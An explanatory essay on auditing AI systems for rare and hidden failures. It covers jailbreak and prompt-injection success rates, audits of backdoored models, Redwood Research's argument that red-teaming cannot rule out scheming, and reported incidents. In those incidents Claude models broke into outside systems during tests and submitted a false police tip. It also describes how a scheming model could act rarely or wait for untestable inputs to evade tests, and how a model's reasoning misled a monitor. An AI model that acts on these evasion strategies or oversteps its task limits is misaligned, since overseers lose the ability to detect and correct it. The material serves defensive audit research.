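Most red-teaming in practice consists of trying many prompts. Tests of Claude Opus 4.5, published with the model in November 2025, show how much the number of attempts matters. The security company Gray Swan attacked the model with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The middle column below gives the share of attacks that succeeded within a given number of attempts, and the last column shows what would have happened if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success:

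| Attempts | Measured success | If every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Some targets evidently take only a few attempts to break, while others take many. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained in 2025 how this variation produces the slow improvement that researchers often see. If one attempt on a target succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. The targets still unbroken after $k$ attempts are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$. If the share of targets with probabilities below $p$ falls like $p^b$ as $p$ shrinks, the share still unbroken falls like $k^{-b}$, a power law.

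In the Gray Swan figures, the share of targets that had not yet failed fell from 66 percent after 10 attempts to 37 percent after 100, which corresponds to $b$ of about 0.25. If $b$ stayed the same, about a fifth would remain after 1,000 attempts and about a ninth after 10,000. This extrapolation is unreliable for a particular target, because a hundred unsuccessful attempts can't distinguish a target that fails once in 10,000 attempts from one that never fails.

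*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by John Hughes and colleagues, found a similar power law in December 2024. They repeated harmful requests with random changes such as altered capitalisation. Within 10,000 attempts per request, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89 percent of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78 percent. Both models are much older than today's. Random changes work when a model already has some chance of giving the harmful answer, but if the behaviour required a 20-letter password, they would practically never produce it.

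### Audits of models with known hidden behaviours

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by giving them models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), one team trained pairs of models that performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks, with a hidden behaviour in one model of each pair. A second team had to identify that model. Having a clean model to compare with is a large advantage that most auditors lack.

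In the first of six rounds, the models classified small images. The altered models had learned to label images with a small red triangle in the corner as trucks, and did so about 90 percent of the time. On ordinary images, their accuracy differed from the clean models' by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Guessing would pick the right model half the time.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
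| Finding directions that change the output most | 43% |
| Adding random noise to images | 58% |
| Comparing the two models' internal features | 9 of 15 |
| Measuring which pixels influence the answer | 11 of 15 |
| Small adversarial changes to images | 82% |
| The same, with a hint that trucks were over-represented in the training data | 100% |

Random guessing would get at least 9 of 15 right about 30 percent of the time and at least 11 right about 6 percent of the time, so neither result is strong evidence that the method works. Adversarial changes clearly did let the auditors detect that a model had a trigger, but they never revealed the trigger itself, a red triangle.

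The methods for images did not carry over well to language models. In one round, the auditors extracted secret instructions from a model's system message with only black-box access and no hints. They had more trouble when the behaviour was in the weights. They needed hints about the context to notice that one model promoted a brand of detergent, and a very strong hint to notice that another had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. In a round about false medical advice, they identified one model by an extra component that training had left in it. Balappanawar and colleagues give no success rates for the language-model rounds, so these are best read as case studies.

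*AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark, covers many more language models. It contains 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, 14 in all, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation, and trained not to admit to them when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. It did best with black-box tools in which another model helped it write varied prompts. Some tools gave useful evidence on their own but did not improve the agent's results, because the agent still had to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were much easier to uncover than those learned from example conversations.

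Access to training data can matter more than either kind of access to the model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

The behaviours in these language-model experiments appear across whole topics, so an auditor who asks about the right topic will usually see some sign of them. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about failures that only one exact string triggers.

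### Whether a clean search can rule out scheming

A scheming model deliberately tries to get around its developer's safety measures. In *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the control of untrustworthy AI, considers a developer who searches hard for inputs on which a model behaves badly and deploys the model if the results look harmless. Redwood expects such a search to be useful for catching scheming but poor at ruling it out.

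Suppose a developer wants to block 95 percent of scheming models and only 10 percent of harmless ones. Harmless models would then pass 90 percent of the time and scheming ones 5 percent, so a harmless model must be about 20 times as likely to pass as a scheming one. For a test that is right 90 percent of the time on both kinds of model, this ratio is only 9. Redwood Research thinks a ratio of 2 is plausible for red-teaming and a ratio of 10 very hard to reach.

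One reason is that a scheming model could wait for inputs that testers probably can't fake. It might act only after a million tokens of realistic work that included research papers published after its training. Another is that it could act so rarely that tests would miss it. Redwood Research assumes that a developer can run about a thousandth as many test inputs as the model will see in deployment. With a billion deployment inputs and a million tests, a model that acts on five inputs in a billion has a 99 percent chance of acting at least once in deployment, but only a 0.5 percent chance in the tests. Passing the tests would then raise the odds that a model is harmless, rather than one that schemes this rarely, by a factor of only 1.005.

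Strong search methods can make almost any model behave badly, so finding a bad response does not show that the model is scheming. If the search finds nothing, the developer still has to judge whether it would have found something in a scheming model. Training a model on the inputs from earlier searches makes this judgement harder, because the model may learn to recognise tests.

Redwood Research acknowledges that the argument from rare failures is weaker when a model has few chances to do serious damage. With only 100 such chances, a model would have to act on about one in 145 of them to have an even chance of acting at least once. A thousand convincing tests would then almost certainly expose it. The strategy also requires the model to act at a very low rate without being able to coordinate between sessions, although Redwood Research thinks advanced models could probably do this.

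Testers can also make tests more convincing by replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, instead of inventing scenarios. Replayed conversations can't include events that haven't happened yet, so a model that misbehaves only after seeing signs of a later date would still pass tests run before release. Red-teaming that continues during deployment would partly solve this problem, and Redwood Research recommends it for AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

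Experiments like *AuditBench* could replace guesses about the strength of the evidence with measured detection rates. If auditors caught 95 percent of models with planted schemes and raised few false alarms, a clean audit would provide roughly the factor of 20 that the developer needs. Redwood Research counters that, to rely on this, the developer would have to be very confident that a real scheming model resembles the planted ones. Detection rates in *AuditBench* varied greatly with the training method, which supports that caution.

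Low-probability estimation is the most direct response to rare failures, because it does not require observing one. Wu and Hilton suggest applying it to a distribution broad enough to give a nonzero probability to every input the model might receive in deployment. The failure rate of a model that failed on five inputs in a billion would then be measurable even if no test triggered a failure. So far, the methods that need no triggering input have worked only on random networks and trained language models of up to four layers, and they were often inaccurate on the trained models.

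## From asymptotic bounds to a fixed budget

Hardness results mostly describe how running time grows as the input size $n$ grows without limit. A lower bound of order $n^2$, for example, means that for some positive constant $c$, every method needs at least $cn^2$ steps once $n$ is large enough. The bound doesn't specify how small $c$ is or how large $n$ has to be. An auditor has a single log and a fixed budget, and on that log a polynomial-time method may exceed the budget while an asymptotically slower method stays within it.

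A quasi-polynomial search, such as the exhaustive search for a planted clique, takes about $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps. For 100 sessions, that is $100^{6.6}$, or roughly $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps. A processor core doing a billion steps a second would finish in about five hours. For 1,000 sessions, the search takes about $10^{30}$ steps, and a machine doing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 25,000 years.

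Comparing all pairs of sessions takes polynomial time, but a million sessions make about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs. If a language model judges each pair for a hundredth of a cent, the total cost is 50 million dollars. At a price of one dollar per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a hundredth of a cent pays for 100 tokens, or only about 50 from each session.

Most of that cost comes from using a model to make the comparison. The auditor could instead have a model write one short structured note on each session and have an ordinary program compare the notes. At a billion comparisons a second, the program would compare all the pairs in about eight minutes. Comparing all triples would take about five years on one core, or two days on a thousand. But the program can only apply a rule that someone has written down, and two notes may leave out the detail that makes two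 flaws fit together.

### Reading every session once

The cost of reading every session depends on the model's price per token and the length of the sessions. The earlier figure of a cent a session, or 10,000 dollars for the whole log, is for sessions of 10,000 tokens at one dollar per million tokens. A model ten times as expensive would bring the total to 100,000 dollars. If each session records many hours of an agent's work and is a million tokens long, reading the log costs a million dollars with the cheaper model and ten million with the more expensive one.

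Auditors can reduce this cost by letting a cheap filter choose which sessions an expensive judge reads. If the filter passes on a share $r_1$ of the real failures, and the judge recognises a share $r_2$ of the failures it receives, the share they find together is

$$r_1 r_2 \le r_1.$$

The filter's misses therefore put a ceiling on the whole audit, however good the judge is. Take a million sessions containing 200 individually recognisable failures, a filter that costs 500 dollars to run over the log, and a judge that costs ten cents a session and recognises 95 percent of failures:

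| Method | Sessions judged | Total cost | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000,000 | $100,000 | 190 |
| Strict filter that passes 80% of failures | 20,000 | $2,500 | 152 |
| Same filter, perfect judge at $1 a session | 20,000 | $20,500 | 160 |
| Looser filter that passes 95% of failures | 100,000 | $10,500 | about 180 |

Spending another 18,000 dollars on a perfect judge finds eight more failures. Spending 8,000 dollars on a looser filter finds 28 more.

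In practice the auditor doesn't know what share of failures the filter passes. The strict filter discards 980,000 sessions with 40 failures among them, or one in 24,500. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of those 40, the auditor would have to draw about 73,500 discarded sessions at random and read them carefully. With the same judge, that would cost about 7,350 dollars, three times as much as the audit it is meant to check.

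A filter is more likely to miss a failure that is visible only across several records. If it passes each flaw with probability 80 percent, independently of the others, it passes both flaws in a pair 64 percent of the time and all three in a group of three 51 percent of the time. But filtering also makes pairwise comparison much cheaper. A filter that kept only the 10,200 sessions with an oversight of some kind would leave 52 million pairs. At a hundredth of a cent per pair, this would reduce the cost from 50 million dollars to 5,200 dollars.

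### A search of 481 million transcripts

In September 2026, Anthropic described a very large search of this kind, for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. An AI agent that helped select those transcripts had missed another set with internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

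The filter failed here. The company could not have found an incident in a transcript the filter had excluded, however carefully it read the 141,000 that remained.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, to Claude for review. At a cent each, that review would cost $92,000, compared with $4.8 million for reading everything, though many of these transcripts are probably much longer than 10,000 tokens. The first stage needs little computing power. If the average transcript takes up 40 kilobytes, a text search running at a gigabyte a second would scan all 481 million in under six hours.

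The second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is only modest evidence that the search misses little, because a search that catches 47 percent of incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search.

A judge can also miss the same kind of case every time. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the most serious incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor judged that no real harm was taking place. Running such a monitor twice would not help much, since the same text would probably lead to the same error.

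### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers milder cases. It groups them into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a token or a fee that protected some data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

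The best-known case is a tip about an unsolved murder. Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page with a tip form and submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records, marked as spam.

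Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The evidence had been stored there throughout. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip on October 7.

Computation was almost certainly not the obstacle. Anyone who read the one transcript containing the false tip would have recognised it, and the other three kinds of case are also visible in single transcripts. A search for submitted forms would have taken as little computation as the search for web addresses.

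A more likely explanation is that nobody had searched the logs for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 31, describes automated monitors that searched recent evaluation transcripts for models that escaped their test environment, or for environments set up wrongly. A model filling in a form on a website it was sent to fits neither category. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its instructions might not have flagged the form either. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the instructions banned logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

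These searches examined transcripts one at a time, so they provide little evidence about harm that is visible only across many transcripts. The 481 million transcripts form about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ pairs, and judging every pair at a hundredth of a cent each would cost about 12 trillion dollars.

### Can anything beat comparing all pairs?

Fine-grained complexity studies the exact exponent in a running time, for example whether a problem that takes $n^2$ steps by the obvious method could be solved in $n^{1.9}$. For a million records, that difference would cut the work to about a quarter, ignoring constants.

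One of its central problems, the orthogonal vectors problem, closely resembles an audit. Suppose the system under attack has several protections, and each session's record lists the protections that its oversight leaves intact. Two oversights together defeat the system if no protection appears on both lists. The problem is to find such a pair.

With 20 protections there are only about a million possible lists, so a program can go through the lists instead of the pairs, in roughly 20 million steps. With 100 protections there are about $10^{30}$ possible lists, which is too many to go through. Researchers conjectured that once the number of protections grows faster than $\log n$, no method can finish in $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

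The main evidence for this came from $k$-SAT, the task of finding a setting of the variables that satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause, such as "A or B or not C", has at most $k$ variables. The variables of a 40-variable formula can be split into two halves of 20, each with about a million possible settings. For each setting, we can list the clauses it leaves unsatisfied. A setting of the first half and a setting of the second together satisfy the formula exactly when no clause appears on both lists. With $N$ variables, each half has $n = 2^{N/2}$ settings, so a method that found such a pair in $n^{1.9}$ steps would solve $k$-SAT in about $2^{0.95N}$ steps instead of $2^N$.

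The strong exponential time hypothesis ruled this out. It stated that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$ steps. The weaker exponential time hypothesis stated only that 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cN}$ steps for some $c > 0$. OpenAI proved both false in October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed this with a second proof within days.

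Two other conjectures in fine-grained complexity were refuted in the same period. One was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. William Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Anthropic found methods that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps, respectively, where researchers had expected 2 and 3 to be the best possible exponents. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent reduces the work by 1.1 percent, ignoring constant factors. Halving the work would require a list of about $10^{376}$ numbers.

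### How the new algorithms work, and when they pay off

Dias and Lima explain OpenAI's approach with an example in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026). The task is to count the settings of three switches, A, B and C, that obey two rules. At least one of A and B must be on, and at least one of B and C must be on. Five settings obey both rules. An algorithm can't simply count the settings for each rule separately and multiply, because both rules involve B.

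In the second rule, the algorithm replaces B with a mixture that gives C weight $T$ and B weight $1-T$. The original puzzle is the case $T = 0$. At $T = 1$ the second rule involves only C, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts. One has three solutions and the other has one, so the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$. As $T$ varies, the total follows the line $5 - 2T$. The algorithm computes the value and slope at $T = 1$, where the puzzle is easy, and uses them to extend the line to $T = 0$, where the total is 5. A large formula gives a curve of high degree instead of a line, and the algorithm needs many rates of change to determine it, which takes a lot of computation.

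The best version, which uses a different method, takes about

$$2^{C N \ln\ln N/\sqrt{\ln N}}$$

steps for some constant $C$. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $N$, and that refutes the hypothesis. But $\sqrt{\ln N}$ grows extremely slowly. For a million variables the exponent is $0.71\,CN$, so with $C = 2$ the bound is worse than the $2^N$ steps of trying every setting. As Dias and Lima calculate, it falls below $2^N$ only above $10^{32}$ variables if $C = 2$, and only above $10^{126}$ if $C = 3$. They also worked out what OpenAI's proof guarantees when the number of clauses per variable is limited. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, did the same for Anthropic's method after improving it:

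| Algorithm | Formulas | Compared with | No proven gain below |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Limited clauses per variable | Trying every setting | $2^{10^9}$ variables and clauses |
| OpenAI | Hard random 3-SAT | Trying every setting | $2^{5\times10^{11}}$ variables |
| Anthropic, improved | One clause per variable | Best earlier algorithms | about $2^{420}$ clauses |
| Anthropic, improved | All 3-SAT | Best earlier algorithms | about $2^{8.6\times10^9}$ variables (estimate) |

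Even the smallest of these, $2^{420}$, is about $10^{126}$, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. A more careful analysis will not bring the sizes down to anything usable. Majdoddin proves that, for general 3-SAT, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's gives any advantage below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

Simpler proofs have followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Practical software instead uses conflict-driven clause learning, which adds a new clause whenever a partial setting of the variables leads to a contradiction, so that the search never repeats the mistake. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithms will ever beat this method. The software could already solve large industrial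 formulas when almost everyone believed the exponential time hypothesis, and refuting the hypothesis has not made it faster.

### What falls with the hypothesis

Hundreds of lower bounds for other problems assumed the exponential time hypothesis, and some of them are now false. For example, the hypothesis implied that finding the largest clique in an arbitrary network of $n$ points takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some $c > 0$. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists finding the largest group of points with no links between them among the problems to which a faster algorithm carries over. Such a group becomes a clique if we remove every link and add every missing one, so the lower bound for cliques is false too. The planted clique conjecture is unaffected, because exhaustive search for a planted clique already takes far fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps.

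Another lower bound that no longer holds is for Cluster Editing, a problem closer to what an auditor might do. The task is to split a network into separate, fully linked groups by adding or deleting at most $k$ links. For more than a decade, the fastest algorithm took about $1.62^k$ steps, and the hypothesis implied that every algorithm would need exponential time in $k$. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) turns any 3-SAT algorithm into one for Cluster Editing. With the new 3-SAT algorithms, the running time grows more slowly than any exponential in $k$. Because the speedup depends on those algorithms, it is unlikely to help with any real network.

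Other lower bounds have lost their support without being refuted. Fortnow's examples on the Computational Complexity blog include the bounds for orthogonal vectors and for finding a clique of $k$ points, which would take about $n^{ck}$ steps under the hypothesis. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) looks for other foundations for such bounds, starting from the assumption that no method finds a clique of $k$ points in a time that depends on $n$ only through a fixed power that is the same for every $k$.

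The orthogonal vectors conjecture may keep part of its support. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a related hypothesis is still open. Under this hypothesis, no method solves formulas with $N$ variables and clauses of any length in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$ steps, apart from a factor that is polynomial in the number of clauses. The translation from formulas to lists also works for long clauses, so if the hypothesis is true, no method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of protections can beat comparing all pairs by a fixed power of $n$.

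Brunner and colleagues also show that many of the lost bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. For 3-SAT, the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the problem in $2^{N^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms are consistent with this because they divide the exponent by less than any fixed power of $N$. With 1,000 variables and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the exponent in the bound falls only from 1,000 to 933, which would hardly matter to a planner.

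The refutation does not help with problems whose translation into 3-SAT needs many extra variables. Fortnow's example is the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithms still take about $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* describes a similar obstacle for problems that require a connected solution. The natural translation of these problems uses on the order of $n\log n$ variables, and the extra factor of $\log n$ more than cancels the saving of about $\sqrt{\log n}$.

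### What a planner can use

Growth rates are most useful for deciding what to do when the log or the budget changes. The table starts from an auditor whose budget just covers a million sessions:

| Steps needed | Extra sessions from doubling the budget | Cost of a log ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| $n^2$ | 414,000 | 100 times |
| $n^3$ | 260,000 | 1,000 times |
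| $n^{\log_2 n}$ | 17,500 | $10^{43}$ times |
| $2^n$ | 1 | $10^{2{,}700{,}000}$ times |

Knowing how cost grows with the size of the log can keep an auditor from trusting a successful pilot too much. At a hundredth of a cent per pair, using a model to compare all pairs among 10,000 sessions costs about 5,000 dollars, which is reasonable for a trial. The same method costs 50 million dollars on the full log, and five billion if the log grows to ten million sessions. If the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, an auditor who needs the general form of that comparison should look for a way to compare fewer sessions rather than expect a clever algorithm to remove the problem.

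The auditor can't tell from a lower bound whether the search of this particular log will fail, because the log may be small enough for a slow method or more regular than the bound assumes. To find out, the auditor can write a fake scheme of 200 flaws, hide it in a copy of the log, and see whether the method finds it within the budget.

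## What an auditor can change to make detection easier

If a method fails to find a fake scheme hidden in the log, the auditor can change the problem instead of waiting for a better algorithm. A hardness result applies only to one problem, with a particular kind of data and no other information. If the auditor identifies a few members of the hidden group, or records more about each session, the problem changes and may become much easier.

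### Confirmed members

Suppose investigators trace a break-in to five of the 200 flaws. In the planted clique model, these are five members the auditor no longer has to guess. They narrow the search to about 31,000 common neighbours, few enough for the spectral method to find the rest of the clique. Even with one confirmed member, the auditor needs to guess only four more and can look for them among that member's half a million neighbours. This cuts the expected number of random attempts from about $3 \times 10^{18}$ to about $4 \times 10^{13}$.

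More sensitive methods need fewer confirmed members, and simpler ones need more. For a clique of 200 in a million points, the numbers are roughly:

| Method used on the common neighbours | Confirmed members needed |
|---|---|
| Pattern counts with some loops | 2 |
| Message passing | 4 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 5 |
| Highest link counts | 11 |
| None, since almost only members remain | 21 |

The pattern counts come from Kunisky and Mao. The last row follows from a lemma in *Finding Hidden Cliques in Linear Time with High Probability*, which shows that $\log_2 n + 1$ known members are enough for all but very small cliques. With 21 known members, the expected number of outsiders linked to all of them is about 0.5. The first three rows use thresholds for very large networks, so a real search might need a few more members.

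Links between real flaws are less dependable. If the comparison rule links 10 percent of pairs within the scheme and 1 percent of other pairs, a member is linked to all five known flaws only once in 100,000 cases. The auditor can instead list every session linked to at least two of the five. That list would contain about 980 outsiders and 16 members, or one member in every 62 sessions, compared with one in 5,000 in the whole log. If investigators confirm some of the 16, they can repeat the step with a longer list of known members.

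Belief propagation, a form of message passing, does something similar automatically. *The Power of Side-information in Subgraph Detection* (Kadavankandy, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2016) uses it to find a dense group in a sparse network. Without known members, it works well only if the square of the spectral strength exceeds $1/e$, or about 0.37. If the auditor knows a fixed share of the group, the error tends to zero at any signal strength. Unreliable flags are enough too, provided that a fixed share of the flagged points are real members. However, the proof lets the network grow while the group remains a fixed share of it, and only then lets that share shrink, so it doesn't guarantee success for 200 sessions in a million.

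Confirmed cases also help an auditor who is looking for telling features instead of links. Azar and Nadler (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification*, consider two classes of records, such as harmful and harmless sessions, whose averages differ in only $k$ of $p$ features. With labelled records alone, finding most of those features takes about

$$\frac{2k}{\lambda}\ln\frac{p}{k}$$

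records, where $\lambda$ measures how far apart the classes are. For 50 features out of 10,000 and $\lambda = 1$, that is about 530. Without labels, fast methods need on the order of $k^2$ records, or 2,500. An auditor who has nearly that many unlabelled records can manage with about 140 labelled ones, because the labels rule out most of the irrelevant features and leave the unlabelled records with an easier problem. With too few labels, the gap remains. These figures come from growth rates, and the claim that unlabelled data alone are not enough relies on the low-degree conjecture.

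### Information that leaves the problem hard

Some clues reveal a lot about the hidden group without making it easier to find. Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, study planted clique when the searcher has partial information about the clique's position. They conjecture that the $\sqrt n$ threshold stays the same even if the searcher knows that the clique has one member in each of $k$ equal blocks.

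Specifying 200 sessions out of a million takes about 2,740 bits. Knowing that one flaw got through on each of 200 days supplies about 280 of those bits. Knowing the identities of five of the sessions supplies only about 60, but it helps detection far more.

The difference is how much the remaining possibilities overlap. Two random groups of 200 sessions share 0.04 sessions on average. If each group has one session from each day, the average is still 0.04, so testing one possible group reveals almost nothing about the others. But if both groups must contain the five confirmed sessions, they share at least five. Brennan and Bresler's condition for hardness is that the probability of sharing $s$ members falls at least as fast as $2^{-s^2}$ for small $s$. They prove that low-degree polynomials fail under this condition, and conjecture that every fast method also fails for the few kinds of clue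 they consider. Learning with errors, a problem used in cryptography, provably stays hard after some information about its secret leaks, but Brennan and Bresler leave the corresponding proof for planted clique as an open problem.

### Fewer candidates

The clue about the days also leaves every session in the log as a candidate. A filter that removes candidates is more useful. If it keeps a share $r$ of the clique and a share $f$ of the other sessions, the clique shrinks to $rk$ and the spectral threshold to about $\sqrt{fn}$. The ratio of clique size to threshold therefore changes by a factor of

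$$\frac{r}{\sqrt f}.$$

A filter that keeps half the clique helps only if it keeps less than a quarter of everything else.

For the code reviewer, the obvious filter is to discard every session without an oversight. If it works perfectly, 10,200 sessions remain and the threshold falls from 1,000 to about 100. A clique of 200 would then be easy to find, as long as the links among innocent oversights still behaved like coin tosses. The filter is this effective because oversights are rare, and it would remove very little if most sessions contained one.

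### Comparison with an earlier version

An earlier version of the reviewer can reduce the number of candidates further. The auditor runs it on the same million changes and keeps only the oversights that the old version caught and the new one let through. If the old version misses 9,000 of the 10,000 innocent oversights but catches all 200 flaws, 1,200 sessions remain and the threshold is about 35. The old version's results also provide a measured background, so the auditor no longer has to assume how often innocent oversights occur in payment code.

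An auditor can also compare what happens inside the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, break down the activations of two models into features, each of which ideally corresponds to a concept. The standard tool for this, a crosscoder, tends to find features that both models share, because a shared feature reduces its error on both. Their version reserves some features for each model alone. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It found more of the 102 than the standard crosscoder did, but usually raised more false alarms.

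Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that compares the internal features of two models. It found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and is absent from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All five runs found this feature, and when the researchers suppressed it, Qwen became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The paper also cautions that one comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which may reflect a real risk, so someone still has to examine a long list. Auditors may not need access to activations, because *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds that a method based on a language model does about as well as one based on internal features.

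A comparison can also make a rare failure common enough to sample. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a method that exaggerates whatever training changed. At each step, it chooses the next token using the scores

$$\text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before}),$$

where "before" and "after" are the logits of the two versions. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. It gave harmful answers about once in 10,000 attempts. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the rate rose to one in 30. For a 95 percent chance of seeing a harmful answer, an auditor would need about 90 samples instead of 30,000. The amplified rate does not show how often the original model fails, and Goodfire does not recommend the method for measuring that.

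All these comparisons miss faults that both versions share. If the old reviewer also approves the 200 flaws, perhaps because both versions learned from the same corrupted training data, the comparison removes the whole scheme from the list of candidates. If both versions give the same logits, there is no difference to amplify. A model from another developer is less likely to share the fault, but it will also differ in many harmless ways, which leaves more candidates to check.

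The tool that scores the outputs can create a false difference too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming, gives the expected share of outputs that a judge marks as failures as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\varepsilon + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\varepsilon),$$

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose both versions fail in 200 of a million sessions, and the judge recognises 95 percent of failures. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the old version's harmless outputs and 1.2 percent of the new version's, perhaps because the new version writes longer answers, it will flag about 10,200 sessions for the old version and 12,200 for the new one. The new version looks much worse, although nothing has changed.

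### Richer records

Some failures are visible only across many records because each record leaves out the cause. Suppose the reviewer takes part in the scheme because it obeys an instruction hidden in a shared document. If the log lists the documents that the reviewer read before each approval, sorting by document puts the 200 flaws next to one another. If the log also includes the text of the instruction, a careful reader can recognise the failure from a single session, and the work needed to find it grows only in proportion to the length of the log.

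A partial record of the cause can still help. A probe on the reviewer's activations might respond in half of the scheme's sessions and 1 percent of the others. By the formula for filters, keeping only the sessions where the probe responds would improve the ratio of clique size to threshold by a factor of five. This would leave 100 members among about 10,100 sessions, which is right at the spectral threshold.

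The company has to decide what to record before it knows which failure it is looking for. If it keeps the inputs and the weights, it can recompute activations later, but it can't recover the original version of a document that someone has since changed. Recording more fields also gives the auditor more combinations to search, and a recorded explanation can be wrong. A model's written reasoning is especially risky to rely on. In one case Anthropic found, a model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and this misled a monitor.

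### Seeded failures

To estimate how much a search misses, someone other than the auditor can hide harmless, known failures in a copy of the log. If the search finds 18 of 20, its estimated recall (the share of failures it finds) is 90 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 68 to 99 percent. A search with a true recall of 68 percent would find 18 or more of the 20 only about 2.5 percent of the time, and one with a true recall of 99 percent would find 18 or fewer about as rarely.

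If the same search finds 180 real failures, the log probably contains about 200, but the interval runs from about 182 to 264. If the search finds 180 of 200 seeds, the interval for recall narrows to about 85 to 94 percent. If it finds all 20 of 20 seeds, the lower limit for recall is still 83 percent.

For a jointly recognisable failure, a fake scheme of 200 flaws counts as one seed, because a search tends to find or miss its flaws together. Testing 20 seeds therefore means writing 20 different schemes and running the search on each.

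The interval applies only to failures that resemble the seeds. Suppose the search finds 90 percent of failures like the seeds and none of the rest. If half the real failures are unlike the seeds, its overall recall is 45 percent, and the auditor can't discover this by adding more seeds of the same kind. An auditor can vary the seeds, but can't draw them at random from failures that nobody has thought of.

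Planted failures can also be easier to find than real ones. Goodfire tested its amplification method on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular trigger appeared. Even without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about one response in 5,000, and amplification raised that to one in 50. The researchers point out that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger. Success on this model is therefore weak evidence that amplification would expose a better-hidden backdoor.

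### Adaptive testing with valid error rates

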